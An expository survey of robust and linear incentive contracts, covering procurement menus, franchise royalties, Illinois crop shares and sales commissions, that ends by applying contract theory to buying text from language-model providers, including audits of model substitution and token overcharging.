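Suppose the supplier's innate cost is 100 or 120 with equal probability, and cutting the bill by e causes him e²/40 units of trouble. The efficient cut is 20, because beyond that point saving another unit causes him more than one unit of trouble. A cut of 20 causes him 10 units of trouble, so the net saving is 10.

If the buyer reimburses the bill, neither supplier has a reason to cut costs, and she pays 110 on average. Under a fixed price, the supplier keeps whatever he saves, so he cuts costs by 20. But the high-cost supplier accepts only if the price is at least 110. The buyer then pays 110 every time, and the low-cost supplier earns 20.

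The buyer does better by letting the supplier choose between a fixed price of 90 and reimbursement of his bill. The low-cost supplier takes the fixed price and cuts his bill to 80, and the remaining 10 just compensates him for his effort. The high-cost supplier would lose 20 at that price, so he takes reimbursement and makes no effort. She now pays 105 on average.

The optimal menu also gets some effort from the high-cost supplier. It offers either a fixed price of 92.5 or reimbursement of a bill of 110 plus a fee of 2.5. The high-cost supplier chooses reimbursement and cuts his bill by 10, and the fee exactly covers the cost of his effort. The low-cost supplier could run up a bill of 110 and keep the fee without making any effort, so the fixed price has to leave him a gain of 2.5. The buyer pays 102.5 on average. Asking the high-cost supplier for a larger cut would save more on his contract,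 but it would raise the low-cost supplier's rent by even more.

With a continuous range of innate costs, distributed according to F with density f, the buyer chooses for each β the effort that maximises

e − ψ(e) − (F(β)/f(β))·ψ′(e).

The last term is the rent she must leave to cheaper suppliers when she asks this one for effort. It plays the same role as the extra term in Alon and colleagues' virtual cost. The supplier with the lowest innate cost makes the efficient cut, and the cut shrinks as innate cost rises.

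To use this formula, the buyer must know ψ and its slope. Suppose she designs the optimal menu for e²/40, but ψ is really e²/20. The low-cost supplier now needs at least 95 to accept a fixed price, so he rejects 92.5, runs up a bill of 110 and collects the fee. The high-cost supplier would lose 2.5 on the contract with the fee and 22.5 at the fixed price, so he rejects both. If the buyer has to have the good, she must reimburse his full 120. Her average payment is 116.25, more than the 110 she would pay if she offered reimbursement alone. With the simpler menu, she would also pay 110 on average, because nobody would take the fixed price of 90.

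### How much the simple menu gives up

Rogerson (2003), in *Simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement and regulation*, showed that offering a choice between a fixed price and a reimbursement contract gives the buyer at least three quarters of the savings over reimbursing everyone that the optimal menu would give. He assumed that innate costs are evenly spread and that trouble is quadratic, as in the example.

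The table shows the best offers of each kind when innate costs are evenly spread between 100 and 120.

| What the buyer offers | Who cuts costs, and by how much | Average payment | Share of optimal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reimbursement only | Nobody | 110 | 0% |
| Fixed price of 100, or reimbursement | Innate cost up to 110: by 20 | 107.5 | 75% |
| 71.1 plus a third of the bill, or reimbursement | Innate cost up to 113.3: by 13.3 | 107.04 | 89% |
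| Optimal menu | Everyone below 120: from 20 down to 0 | 106.67 | 100% |

Rogerson's fraction is easy to check. Let k be the largest net saving a supplier can make, here 10, and Δ the width of the range of innate costs. If Δ is at least 2k, the two-item menu saves k²/(2Δ) on average and the optimal menu saves 2k²/(3Δ), so the fraction is exactly 3/4. If Δ is smaller, the fraction is higher.

*Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts* (Chu and Sappington, 2007) finds that the result depends heavily on the even spread. In its model, the probability that the innate cost lies in the lowest fraction u of the range is u^δ. A δ of 1 gives the even spread, and a δ of 4 puts about 94 per cent of suppliers in the upper half of the range. If innate costs range from 100 to 140 and δ is 4, the best fixed price is 130. Every supplier accepts it, but the buyer saves only 2 on average, compared with 3.67 under the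 optimal menu. The price must be high enough for the many high-cost suppliers to accept, so it overpays the low-cost ones.

Chu and Sappington propose replacing the fixed price with a lump sum plus a share of the bill, as in the third row of the table. In this example, the buyer reimburses 40 per cent of the bill and saves 3.6. They prove that this pair of contracts achieves more than 2/e, or about 73.6 per cent, of the optimal gain for every δ and every width of the range.

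Their most dramatic comparison comes when the range widens to 100–200 with a δ of 4. The fixed-price menu then secures 19 per cent of the optimal gain and the cost-sharing pair 80 per cent, but the optimal gain is only 0.27, on an average innate cost of 180. The choice between the two pairs matters more in the narrower range, where it is worth 1.6.

These results also assume that every supplier finds cutting costs equally burdensome. *Simple menus of cost‐based contracts with monotone optimal effort* (An and Zhang, 2018) drops this assumption. A wasteful supplier might have more easy savings to make than a lean one, so that the optimal effort rises with the innate cost. The fixed-price menu can then do very badly if it induces only some suppliers to make an effort, because it leaves out the suppliers who should cut costs most.

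### A buyer who does not know how burdensome cutting costs is

Cost sharing works well if the buyer can set the right share, but to do that she needs to know ψ. *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement* (Garrett 2014) studies a buyer who has a prior over innate costs but not over ψ. She knows only that effort can yield the supplier a net saving of at least k, as Carroll explains in his survey. Garrett proves that she minimises her largest expected payment by letting the supplier choose between a fixed price and cost reimbursement.

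The example with two suppliers shows why. Suppose the buyer knows that the net saving is at least 10, and again offers a choice between a fixed price of 90 and reimbursement. The low-cost supplier accepts the fixed price whatever ψ looks like, because he keeps all his savings and bears all the effort, and so cares only about the net saving. If the net saving is larger than 10, the high-cost supplier may take the fixed price too, which can only reduce what the buyer pays. Her average payment is therefore never above 105.

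No other contract has a lower maximum. Suppose each unit cut causes the supplier half a unit of trouble, up to a cut of 20, and further cuts are not worth making. The net saving is again 10. To get a cut of e from the high-cost supplier, the buyer has to pay him e/2, so she saves e/2. But the low-cost supplier can produce the same bill with no effort, so she has to pay him an extra e/2. The two suppliers are equally likely, so the gain and the loss cancel out, and even a buyer who knew ψ exactly would pay 105 on average.

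A cost-sharing contract can do much worse. Suppose the buyer lets the supplier choose between reimbursement and a payment of 60 plus half the bill, which gives him half of any saving below 120. This also costs her 105 on average if each unit cut takes half a unit of trouble. But if each unit takes three quarters of a unit of trouble and cuts of up to 40 are possible, the net saving available is still 10, yet neither supplier cuts anything because he would keep only half of what he saved. The low-cost supplier still collects 10 more than his bill because his innate cost is low. The buyer pays 115 on average, 5 more than with reimbursement alone.

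The menu is consistent with Carroll's result that menus do not improve the guarantee. If the supplier controls his bill exactly, the buyer could replace the menu with a single contract that pays the larger of 90 and the bill.

Other schemes sometimes have the same worst case as the simple menu, but Garrett shows that none of them weakly dominates it, which answers part of Börgers' objection to worst-case criteria. *Robust Procurement Design* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) gives a buyer a way to choose among such schemes when she has a model of the good's value and the seller's cost but does not fully trust it. She first finds the mechanisms with the best worst case, then picks the one that does best on average if her model is right. This caution leads her to buy more from the least efficient sellers and less from those with intermediate costs.

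The buyer in Garrett's model still needs a reliable value for k. If the net saving in the example were 8 instead of 10, the low-cost supplier would turn down the price of 90, and she would gain nothing from offering it. A price of 92 would have led him to cut his costs and lowered her average payment to 106.

### What an outsider can infer from the supplier's profit

Critics often complain that incentive contracts enrich suppliers. Britain privatised its utilities in the 1980s and regulated them in ways that rewarded cost cutting. Their profits later angered the public, and the Blair government responded with a windfall tax. Garrett (2021), in *Payoff implications of incentive contracting*, asks what we can infer from such profits about the public's gain.

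He takes the view of an analyst who knows the distribution of innate costs but not ψ. The analyst can learn the distribution from past contracts that reimbursed the bill, because a supplier who keeps none of his savings makes no effort, so his bill equals his innate cost. The analyst assumes that ψ is increasing and convex and that the buyer will learn it before she designs the optimal menu.

The analyst cannot say how large the gains will be, since suppliers might not respond to incentives at all. But the buyer's gain and the supplier's rent both depend on ψ′, the supplier's marginal disutility of effort at the level the menu induces. The supplier's expected rent is the average of (F/f)·ψ′. The buyer's expected gain over reimbursement is at least the average of (F/f)·h·ψ′, where h is the rate at which F/f rises with the innate cost. If innate costs are evenly spread, h is 1 and the two averages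 are equal, so when the supplier's expected rent is 3, the buyer saves at least 3 on average.

The bound may be higher or lower for other distributions. With Chu and Sappington's δ of 4, h is only 1/4, so the buyer may gain as little as a quarter of what the supplier earns. She is better protected when most suppliers have low costs and a few have very high ones. Garrett notes that studies of water companies, electric utilities and urban transport have found this pattern. In an example based on Gagnepain and Ivaldi's estimates for French urban transport, the buyer is guaranteed a large fraction of the surplus.

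A high profit therefore doesn't prove that the contract is bad. But this argument works only if the buyer designs the contract well, and a buyer who never learns ψ can't be sure of having done so.

### What buyers do

Buyers rarely let the supplier choose the type of contract. *Contract Types* (Manuel, 2014) reports that in United States federal agencies, the contracting officer typically decides between a fixed price and cost reimbursement before inviting offers. The officer considers factors such as the complexity and urgency of the requirement, the amount of price competition, and what happened in earlier purchases. In negotiated purchases, the contract type can be open to bargaining, which is the closest the system comes to offering a menu of contracts.

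The law limits which contracts agencies can use. They may not use cost reimbursement for commercially available goods, and sealed bidding must lead to a fixed price, with or without an adjustment for economic conditions. Congress has also banned contracts that pay the supplier's costs plus a percentage of them, because they let the supplier earn more by spending more. Reimbursement in Garrett's menu is safer in this respect because it adds no margin that grows with the bill.

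Bajari and Tadelis (2000), in *Incentive versus Transaction Costs*, explain the influence of complexity with a different model, based on private construction. The buyer has to pay for a design before work starts, and a complex project is expensive to specify completely. Gaps in the design lead to changes later, and renegotiating a fixed price is costly. They conclude that cost-plus contracts suit complex projects and fixed prices suit simple ones. Unlike in Rogerson's model, the choice depends on the project and not on the supplier's private information, so an officer can make it without asking the supplier anything.

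Complexity can also make a fixed price expensive before any renegotiation. The menu models assume that the supplier knows his innate cost when he signs. According to *Procurement Choices and Infrastructure Costs*, bidders for major infrastructure projects often don't know their costs, so they add a contingency to their price. Contracts that demand great certainty about budgets and deadlines then carry a disproportionate premium, which may exceed the efficiency gains.

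Buyers usually offer one contract, but regulators in the United Kingdom offer a menu. Oxera's *Menu regulation* (2018) describes their approach as a version of Laffont and Tirole's model in which companies choose from a continuous range of contracts, not just two. A regulator deals with the same few companies for years and collects detailed accounts from them, so it has more information for designing a menu than an officer buying something for the first time.

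## Do contracts in existing markets look like the robust ones?

Many people who cannot watch the work they pay for do use fixed-share contracts. In franchising, the owner of a brand licenses other people to run outlets under that brand. The franchisee, who is the agent, pays a royalty on his sales and keeps the rest. Lafontaine and Blair report in *The Evolution of Franchising and Franchise Contracts* that 92 per cent of 931 franchisors in their 2006 data charged a royalty on sales. The median and most common rate was 5 per cent, and most rates were between 3 and 7 per cent.

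The royalty rate usually stays the same however much an outlet sells. In an earlier survey by Lafontaine, 93 of 117 franchisors had a constant rate, 18 lowered it as sales rose and 2 raised it. Variable rates may be becoming more common. The share of franchisors quoting a range instead of a single rate rose from 5 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2006. Some of these vary the rate with sales, and others charge new franchisees less for the first few years.

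A chain generally charges all its franchisees the same royalty rate and keeps it for years. Lafontaine and Shaw (1999), in *The dynamics of franchise contracting*, followed about 1,000 franchisors a year from 1980 to 1992. They found that rates differed widely between firms but seldom changed within a firm, and that firms did not systematically raise or lower their rates as they became established.

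Both sides have to work in a franchise, since the franchisor maintains the brand, so the robust model that fits best is that of Carroll and Bolte. In it, the franchisee's share α should be as high as possible while still making it worthwhile for the franchisor to do her part. If an outlet's expected sales are E[y], running it costs the franchisee c and supporting it costs the franchisor s, the condition is

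(1 − α)·(E[y] − c/α) ≥ s.

Suppose an outlet has expected sales of 100 and the franchisor spends 1 on supporting it. The royalty should then be about 3.7 per cent if the outlet costs 70 to run and 7.3 per cent if it costs 80. A franchisee with a thinner margin is easier to tempt into a cheaper way of working, so the franchisor can count on fewer sales and needs a larger share of them to cover its support costs.

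A uniform rate does not by itself contradict the model, because a franchisor who could not tell the two outlets apart would charge both 7.3 per cent. But a chain that collects royalties knows what each outlet sells, and under the condition the best rate depends on sales as well as costs. The model also implies that the franchisor takes the remaining surplus as a fixed fee, so for a franchise of given value a higher royalty should come with a lower fee. Lafontaine and Shaw found no such relationship within firms.

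Bhattacharyya and Lafontaine (1995), in *Double-Sided Moral Hazard and the Nature of Share Contracts*, noted that share contracts are often linear and vary less than theory suggests. They explained this with a model in which both parties exert effort and there are no unknown actions. Output depends on one combined measure of the two efforts, so a linear contract can give each party the right incentive at the margin. Carroll and Bolte credit Kim and Wang (1998) with the objection that almost any family of contracts with one adjustable number can do the same. The model therefore explains why a linear contract is good enough, but not why franchisors prefer it to the alternatives.

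### Half the crop, whatever the soil

Crop sharing allows a better test of whether rates follow costs and output, because agronomists can measure land quality. Young and Burke (2000), in *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts*, studied 935 Illinois leases under which the tenant farmer pays the landlord a share of the harvest. In the north of the state, 95 per cent of these leases split the crop equally, although the best farms in a county can be nearly twice as productive as the worst. In the south, where the soil is poorer on average, 54 per cent gave the tenant two thirds, 31 per cent three fifths and 14 per cent a half.

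Carroll's best share for the tenant, √(c/E[y]), should fall as land improves. If a 50 per cent share is right for one farm, a farm that costs the same to work and yields twice as much should give the tenant about 35 per cent. Shares differ between north and south in the predicted direction, but within the north they hardly vary with land quality. Southern tenants also typically get a larger share than northern tenants on equally good soil.

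Hurwicz and Shapiro's result fits the north better than the south. With quadratic costs, the half share has the best worst-case ratio however productive the farm is. Two thirds would be best in the south only if costs there rose with the harvest to the power 1.5 instead of 2, which seems unlikely because farmers in both regions grow the same crops by similar methods.

A randomised trial in Uganda, reported by Burchardi, Gulesci and colleagues in *Moral Hazard*, suggests that an equal split can suit the landlord. The charity BRAC leased plots to 304 women for half the harvest and, after they had signed, raised the share of a randomly chosen group to 75 per cent. These tenants produced 60 per cent more than those who kept half, partly by using more fertiliser and planting riskier crops, but a quarter of the larger harvest was still less than half of the smaller one. Another group kept the half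 share and received extra money that did not depend on the harvest. Their output did not change significantly, so the larger harvests came from the stronger incentive and not the extra income.

The landlord lost from this change, because a quarter of a harvest that is 60 per cent larger is 20 per cent less than half of the original. Quadratic costs would imply a 50 per cent increase in output, close to what the trial found. If output responds to the tenant's share at the same rate throughout, the landlord earns the most when that share is about 54 per cent. This estimate is rough because the trial covered two seasons. If the true increase in output were 40 per cent, the landlord's best choice would be a tenant's share of 45 per cent.

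A uniform share also affects who gains from good land. Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, examined over 6,000 Illinois farms and found that a tenant's net income per acre rose by $5.60, about 16 per cent of the median, for every ten points on a soil rating. Tenants on better land might earn this extra income by working harder. But for the landlord to get the whole benefit of better soil when the tenant keeps half the crop, the tenant's yields would have to rise with soil quality twice as fast as they do under standard farming. Standard farming adds 1.04 bushels of corn per acre for each point on the rating, and the tenants added 0.94.

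Burke concludes that tenants on good land are paid more because landlords follow a local norm. Higher pay on good land does not rule out a robust contract, though, because Hurwicz and Shapiro's farmer also earns more on better land under a half share. Shares change at a regional border when the soil does not, which is stronger evidence for a local norm.

In the survey that Young and Burke used, 41 per cent of 1,704 Illinois leases charged a fixed rent per acre instead of a share of the crop. Charging a fixed rent is equivalent to selling the tenant the project.

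### Commissions that accelerate

Salespeople's effort is also hard to observe, and some receive a constant rate. American estate agents usually charge 6 per cent of a house's price. But in enterprise software (large systems sold to businesses), the rate typically rises with the amount sold. *REPOST* (2013), a post on an economics blog, describes a typical schedule that pays 2 per cent for sales of $100,000 in a quarter, 5 per cent for $500,000, 8 per cent for $1 million and up to 25 per cent for $8 million.

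A commission rate that rises with quarterly sales rewards a salesperson for moving deals into the same quarter. If the rate applies to all sales in the quarter, selling $500,000 in each of two quarters might earn him $50,000, while selling $1 million in one quarter and nothing in the other earns him $80,000. He can offer customers a discount to sign at the right time, and at a commission of 8 per cent, each dollar of discount reduces his commission by only eight cents.

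Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, found that salespeople at a leading software vendor agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal would pay them more. The mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue. In terms of Carroll's model, the discount is an action that pays the agent well and the principal badly. A constant commission rate would remove salespeople's reason to time discounts this way.

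Larkin's result is a reason to recommend constant rates, but it is also evidence against the claim that firms use robust contracts, since these firms chose the accelerating schedule. They may have had good reason, because the vendor could have gained more than the 6 to 8 per cent it lost through mispricing if the high rates led salespeople to work harder or attracted better ones.

Quotas create similar problems. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) reports that when one Fortune 500 company dropped them, its sales rose by $1 million a month, although that figure is hard to interpret without the company's total sales. Managers who have their own quotas also manipulate their staff's quotas. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used pay records from 244 firms to study managers' decisions to keep poor performers or ease their quotas. He attributes 13 to 15 per cent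 of these decisions to the managers' wish to meet their own targets.

### Other explanations for linear pay

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom offered the best-known alternative in 1987. Their agent works over a period of time and watches his results accumulate. The environment is steady, and his attitude to risk does not change as he becomes richer, so the principal has no reason to give him a stronger incentive at one moment than at another. A constant incentive adds up to a constant share of total output. With quadratic costs y²/(2k), the best share is

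α = k/(k + r·σ²),

where r measures the agent's risk aversion and σ² is the variance of output. A noisier job should therefore pay a smaller share. If r·σ² equals k, the share is a half, and doubling the variance reduces it to a third. Noise does not appear in Carroll's formula. Even so, Holmström and Milgrom suspected that "the great robustness of linear rules" was the real reason for their popularity, in a passage that Carroll quotes.

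In Peter Diamond's 1998 model, a manager chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to run. A pay schedule with bends would encourage him to take too much risk or too little. When the sums at stake are large compared with the cost of his effort, avoiding this problem matters most, and the best schedule is close to a straight line. The principal knows what the manager can do, so this explanation for near-linear pay does not depend on unknown actions.

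Carroll and Meng (2016), in *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, consider an agent who learns his luck before he chooses his effort. Output is effort plus luck, and the principal knows only that luck averages zero and how bad it can be. A constant rate of pay per unit of output induces the same effort whatever the agent's luck, so her expected payoff does not depend on the distribution of luck. Suppose effort x costs x²/40 and bad luck never reduces output by more than 5. The best contract pays nothing up to an output of 2.5 and 75 per cent of everything above it. If bad luck could reduce output by as much as 10, the rate would fall to 50 per cent. A contract of this form is best only if good luck has no upper limit.

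Custom can sustain a contract whether or not it is optimal. Young and Burke model landlords and tenants who renew their leases periodically and care about both their expected returns and conforming with their neighbours. The likely outcome in their model is the pattern seen in Illinois, where large areas have nearly uniform terms that change abruptly at a border. Simple fractions make good customs because they spare the parties a long negotiation that might spoil the relationship. Almost all the Illinois shares are fractions with a denominator of two, three or five, and the parties nearly always apply one share to every crop.

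But custom can also preserve a complicated schedule. Kwak (2014), who worked in enterprise software, writes in *The Cost of Comp Plans* that "tribal custom" typically governs sales in that industry. Custom therefore explains uniform terms better than it explains linear ones.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What should change the rate | What else it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown actions | The agent's cost relative to expected output | More linear pay where the principal knows less about the agent's options |
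| Steady environment and constant risk aversion | Noise and the agent's risk aversion | The agent shares in losses as well as gains |
| Choice of risk (Diamond) | No simple rule | Pay closer to linear as the stakes grow |
| Luck seen before effort | The worst possible luck | No pay below a threshold |
| Custom | The rate that neighbours use | Simple fractions, and jumps at regional borders |

The evidence from Illinois suggests that custom explains tenants' shares there. Burke found no significant relationship between soil quality and the variance of tenants' incomes, so comparing shares across soils there is a weak test of whether shares respond to noise. A better test would compare jobs with similar costs and expected output but different amounts of noise. Holmström and Milgrom's formula implies lower shares in the noisier jobs, while Carroll's implies equal shares.

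Stable franchise royalties could reflect either robustness or custom. By Antic and Georgiadis's reasoning, a cautious franchisor who has tried only constant rates would leave her rate alone, as would one who was following custom. However, chains that charge every franchisee the same rate for years are not choosing each franchisee's rate at random, although doing so would raise their guarantee in Carroll's model.

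Robust contracts are meant for principals who don't know all of the agent's options, but none of these field studies varied what the principal knew about those options. DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment and the trial in Uganda randomised the contract and measured how agents responded. A test of why people choose linear contracts would have to randomise the principal's information and record which contract she offers.

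The earlier example in which careful work yields 0, 100 or 200 could be used in a laboratory experiment. Participants acting as principals would choose between paying a bonus of 141 for the top output and paying a 35.4 per cent share of output. Both cost the same on average if the agent can only work carefully or be idle, but the share guarantees the principal far more if the agent may have other options. The experimenter would tell half the participants that the list of options is complete and the other half that it may not be. The second group should choose the share more often if robustness explains linear pay, but equally often if people choose it because it is familiar or easy to explain.

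## Can such contracts be run in the market for AI-generated text?

Companies that run large language models sell text by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A buyer picks a model from a price list, sends a request and pays for each token that comes back. She can't see which model wrote the text, so the provider's choice of model is the hidden effort. Saig and colleagues designed their cost-robust contracts for this market.

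### What a price per token rewards

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues estimate from OpenAI's list prices that an average answer costs 0.47 cents to produce with GPT-4o and 0.03 cents with the smaller GPT-4o mini. A reseller that charges for GPT-4o but runs GPT-4o mini therefore cuts its cost by 94 per cent. The customer pays the same price per token whichever model runs, so raising that price does not make the swap less attractive.

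A buyer who reads only a handful of answers is unlikely to notice if the seller uses GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each answer with one from a reference model, GPT-4o wins 54 per cent of comparisons and GPT-4o mini wins 44 per cent.

The provider can also bill for more tokens than the model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much for the same text.

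If providers had to publish the probability the model gave to each token, a false report could be exposed by a token the model would not have been allowed to choose. Many providers let a model choose only among the most likely next tokens, whose probabilities add up to some cutoff such as 0.95. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible way to split a text is NP-hard, but a provider can overcharge without finding it. Their program splits a few tokens, then reports the split version if it is still plausible and the true tokens if it isn't. With a small Llama model set to produce more random output, the program could overcharge users by up to 11.2 per cent at a cutoff of 0.99, 1.8 per cent at 0.95 and 0.28 per cent at 0.90. The experiment did not test whether any provider does this.

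### What audits of commercial services found

There is more evidence about which models providers run. Gao, Liang and Guestrin tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses at which providers serve a model) that offered versions of Llama. Because anyone can download Llama's weights, the numbers that define a trained model, they could compare each endpoint's text with text from the original. As Bruckner (2026) recounts in *One Token Is Enough*, 11 of the 31 did not match.

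A mismatch does not prove fraud. Some providers compress the weights to save money, and some of them disclose this. Bruckner also lists updated weights and caching as innocent explanations.

Bruckner's own audit relies on language models being bad at choosing at random. Asked for a random number between 1 and 100, one model answered 42 every time, while another mostly chose 47. Bruckner put ten such questions in four languages to 165 models, for a total of 34 dollars, and compared the patterns of answers. He directly compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten of these pairs, the answers differed more than they did in the most similar 5 per cent of pairs of different models. The method makes mistakes 7.3 per cent of the time when its threshold is set so that false alarms and misses are equally common.

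In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries where the developers do not sell them. They found 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models at each of three services with a fingerprinting tool, which identifies a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the tool identified a different model from the one on sale. Two services that sold GPT-5 returned text resembling that of GLM-4, a much smaller open model.

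Cost-cutting explains only some of these results. In four of the 11 cases, the tool pointed to a larger or newer model than the one on sale, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5 mini, which a seller trying to save money would be unlikely to choose. In the study's most striking result, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers, yet the tool identified it as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. Either the tool missed a substitution or something else about the resellers' service made the answers worse.

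The amount a buyer must pay to rule out a substituted model can depend heavily on the test. A service selling GPT-4o mini appeared to be running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and Zhang and colleagues ran both models on two benchmarks. On difficult science questions, GPT-4o mini scored 44.6 per cent and Qwen 42.9 per cent. On competition mathematics, they scored 14.4 and 3.3 per cent. By the formula for expected pay, b·TP/(TP − FP), a buyer who pays for each correct answer must expect to pay about 27b to rule out Qwen with the science questions, but only 1.3b with the mathematics.

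The buyer must also be able to hold the seller to the contract. Individuals who disclose little about their identity run 15 of the 17 resale services, and four of the 17 had closed by publication.

### The first test of cost-robust pay

In 2024, Saig and colleagues tested their contracts on three sizes of Llama 2 and CodeLlama, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, all since superseded by newer models. The test was a calculation, and nobody worked under the contracts. They took each model's scores from public benchmarks, estimated its running cost and calculated the payments that would make the largest model, which the buyer wants, the provider's best choice.

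The costs come from measurements of the electricity each model uses, priced at 10.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Running the three Llama 2 models costs about $0.18, $0.24 and $0.64 per million tokens. The cost-aware contract uses all three figures, while the cost-robust one uses only the difference between the highest and lowest, about $0.46, as the value of b.

The first tasks were short programming problems, for which the provider is paid only if the code passes its tests. The cost-robust payment was 14.9 per cent higher than the cost-aware one on MBPP, a set of 974 beginners' problems, and 14.7 per cent higher on HumanEval, a harder set of 164. Payments were larger on MBPP because the largest model's advantage over the others was smaller there.

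The premium is nearly the same on both sets because it depends on the costs, not the tasks. The agent is tempted to use the middle model instead, so a buyer who knows the costs has to cover a difference of 0.64 − 0.24 = 0.40, while the cost-robust buyer covers 0.46. The ratio is 1.145 with these rounded costs, close to the results on both sets.

The premium is low because the buyer's bound b exactly equals the true spread and the two cheaper models cost almost the same. If she had set b at twice the true spread, she would have paid about 2.3 times as much as the cost-aware buyer.

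The second experiment used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations in which GPT-4 scores each reply from 1 to 10. The table shows the results for contracts that never pay less for a higher score. Amounts are in dollars per million tokens, and each row gives the contract that minimizes that row's quantity.

| What the buyer minimises | Knowing the costs | Knowing only their spread | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
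| Expected pay | 4.19 | 4.82 | 15% |
| Largest payment | 6.16 | 6.63 | 7.6% |
| Standard deviation of pay | 1.71 | 1.83 | 7% |

Saig and colleagues put the increase in the largest payment at 1.7 per cent, but the amounts they report imply 7.6 per cent.

The contract with the smallest maximum payment pays nothing for the lowest score, a base rate for the scores in between and a higher rate for the top score. A buyer could explain this to a provider in one sentence. The contract with the lowest expected pay gives 12.2 for the top score and nothing for any other.

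The size of the payments matters more than the premium for not knowing the costs. Even the cost-robust buyer's cheapest contract has an expected payment of 4.82 for text that costs 0.64 to produce. The payments imply that the largest model gets the top score about 39 per cent of the time and the best alternative about 36 per cent, so the buyer has to offer a lot of money to reward a difference of less than four percentage points. Dropping the requirement that better scores never earn less cuts expected pay to 0.92, but the provider then receives large payments, up to 73.4, on rare occasions and can earn less for a better answer.

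The buyer would also struggle to measure such a small difference. With 80 conversations, the standard error of a difference between two such percentages is about eight points if the scores are independent. If the true gap were two points instead of four, the provider would earn more by running a smaller model. Saig and colleagues warn that benchmark prompts do not represent the much greater variety of real users' requests.

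### Paying for a closer look only when it is needed

Scoring text costs money too. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues use AlpacaEval's estimate of 30 cents to have a person compare an answer with the reference, about 60 times what GPT-4o costs to run. Under their adaptive contract, the buyer first checks for free whether the answer is longer than 250 characters, then uses the result to decide whether to pay for the comparison. The provider chooses between GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, and each winning answer is worth 2 dollars to the buyer.

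A buyer cannot get the seller to use GPT-4o by basing payment on answer length alone. GPT-4o writes long answers 89 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 79 per cent for GPT-3.5, so a bonus for long answers favours GPT-4o mini and a bonus for short ones favours GPT-3.5. A buyer who never inspects answers therefore settles for GPT-4o mini, whose answers are worth 88 cents on average. If she inspects every answer, she can get GPT-4o, whose answers are worth 1.08 dollars, but she keeps only about 76 cents after the inspections.

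Under the best adaptive contract, the buyer inspects only short answers, and pays 47 cents for a short answer that wins its comparison and 3 cents for any long answer. GPT-4o gives a short answer about one time in nine, so inspections cost 3.3 cents per answer on average, and payments add 5.1 cents. The buyer keeps $1.00, which is 14 per cent more than under the best contract that treats all answers alike.

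This calculation takes the provider's costs from list prices, but the buyer can guard against a large error in them by paying more. If she doubled every payment, the provider would still use GPT-4o at twice the assumed costs, and she would keep about 95 cents. She can afford a generous b because running the models costs so little compared with what a good answer is worth.

Saig, Garbuz and colleagues repeated the calculation on 100 random resamples of the prompts. The adaptive contract was strictly better in about 90 per cent of them, usually by between 1.5 and 21 per cent. It was also better when they raised or lowered the inspection cost by a factor of up to five. The gain depends on the value of a winning answer, since no inspection is worthwhile when that value is very low and the buyer may as well inspect everything when it is very high.

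They then applied the method to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from software projects, using six OpenAI models. GPT-5 fixes 65 per cent of the bugs at a cost of 140, and GPT-5 mini fixes 59.8 per cent at a cost of 18. If the buyer judged GPT-5 by a single bug, she would have to offer 2,355 for fixing it and would expect to pay 1,531, about 11 times the cost of the work. Testing more bugs lets her pay the provider less. If each test costs her 125, the best plan is to run three and then 17 more only after certain results.

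In a version with two initial tests, the buyer should run further tests after two passes if testing is cheap and after two failures if it is expensive. GPT-5 passes both about 42 per cent of the time and fails both only 12 per cent of the time, so testing further only after two failures requires fewer extra tests. If testing is very expensive, she should stop after the first two.

Finding the best plan is quick if there are few models or if the two evaluations are independent. In general, even approximating the best plan to within a constant factor is NP-hard.

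Inspecting at random can save the buyer money, but without further limits no contract is the best one, because she can always halve the chance of an inspection and double the payments that depend on it. Repeated enough times, this leads to an enormous payment that the provider almost never receives. Saig, Garbuz and colleagues consider two ways to rule this out. Under the first, inspection can only lower the provider's pay. Under the second, the buyer cannot commit to a probability of inspection, so she must be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting. Random inspection can still help under either rule, but the gain may be small. In one example, it reduces her total expected cost from 6.6 to 6.375 under the first rule and to 6.315 under the second.

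### When the provider also chooses how long the model works

Newer models can spend more or fewer tokens on a problem before answering, so a provider can also save money by cutting this short. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, let the provider choose both the model and the number of tokens x. The accuracy of the answers is

q(x) = M·(1 − e^(−kx)),

where M is the highest accuracy the model can reach and k measures how quickly it gets there. The buyer sees only accuracy and pays a share α of its value, which amounts to a fixed price for each correct answer.

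The provider keeps adding tokens until another one would cost more than it earns. Let c be the cost of a token and let τ = c/(M·k), the smallest share at which even the first token is worth producing. Accuracy is then M·(1 − τ/α), and the buyer keeps

(1 − α)·M·(1 − τ/α).

The buyer's best share is √τ, which leaves her M·(1 − √τ)². Carroll's best share and guarantee have the same form, with the ratio of cost to expected output in place of τ. Here, though, the buyer knows every option the provider has, and the square root comes from diminishing returns to tokens.

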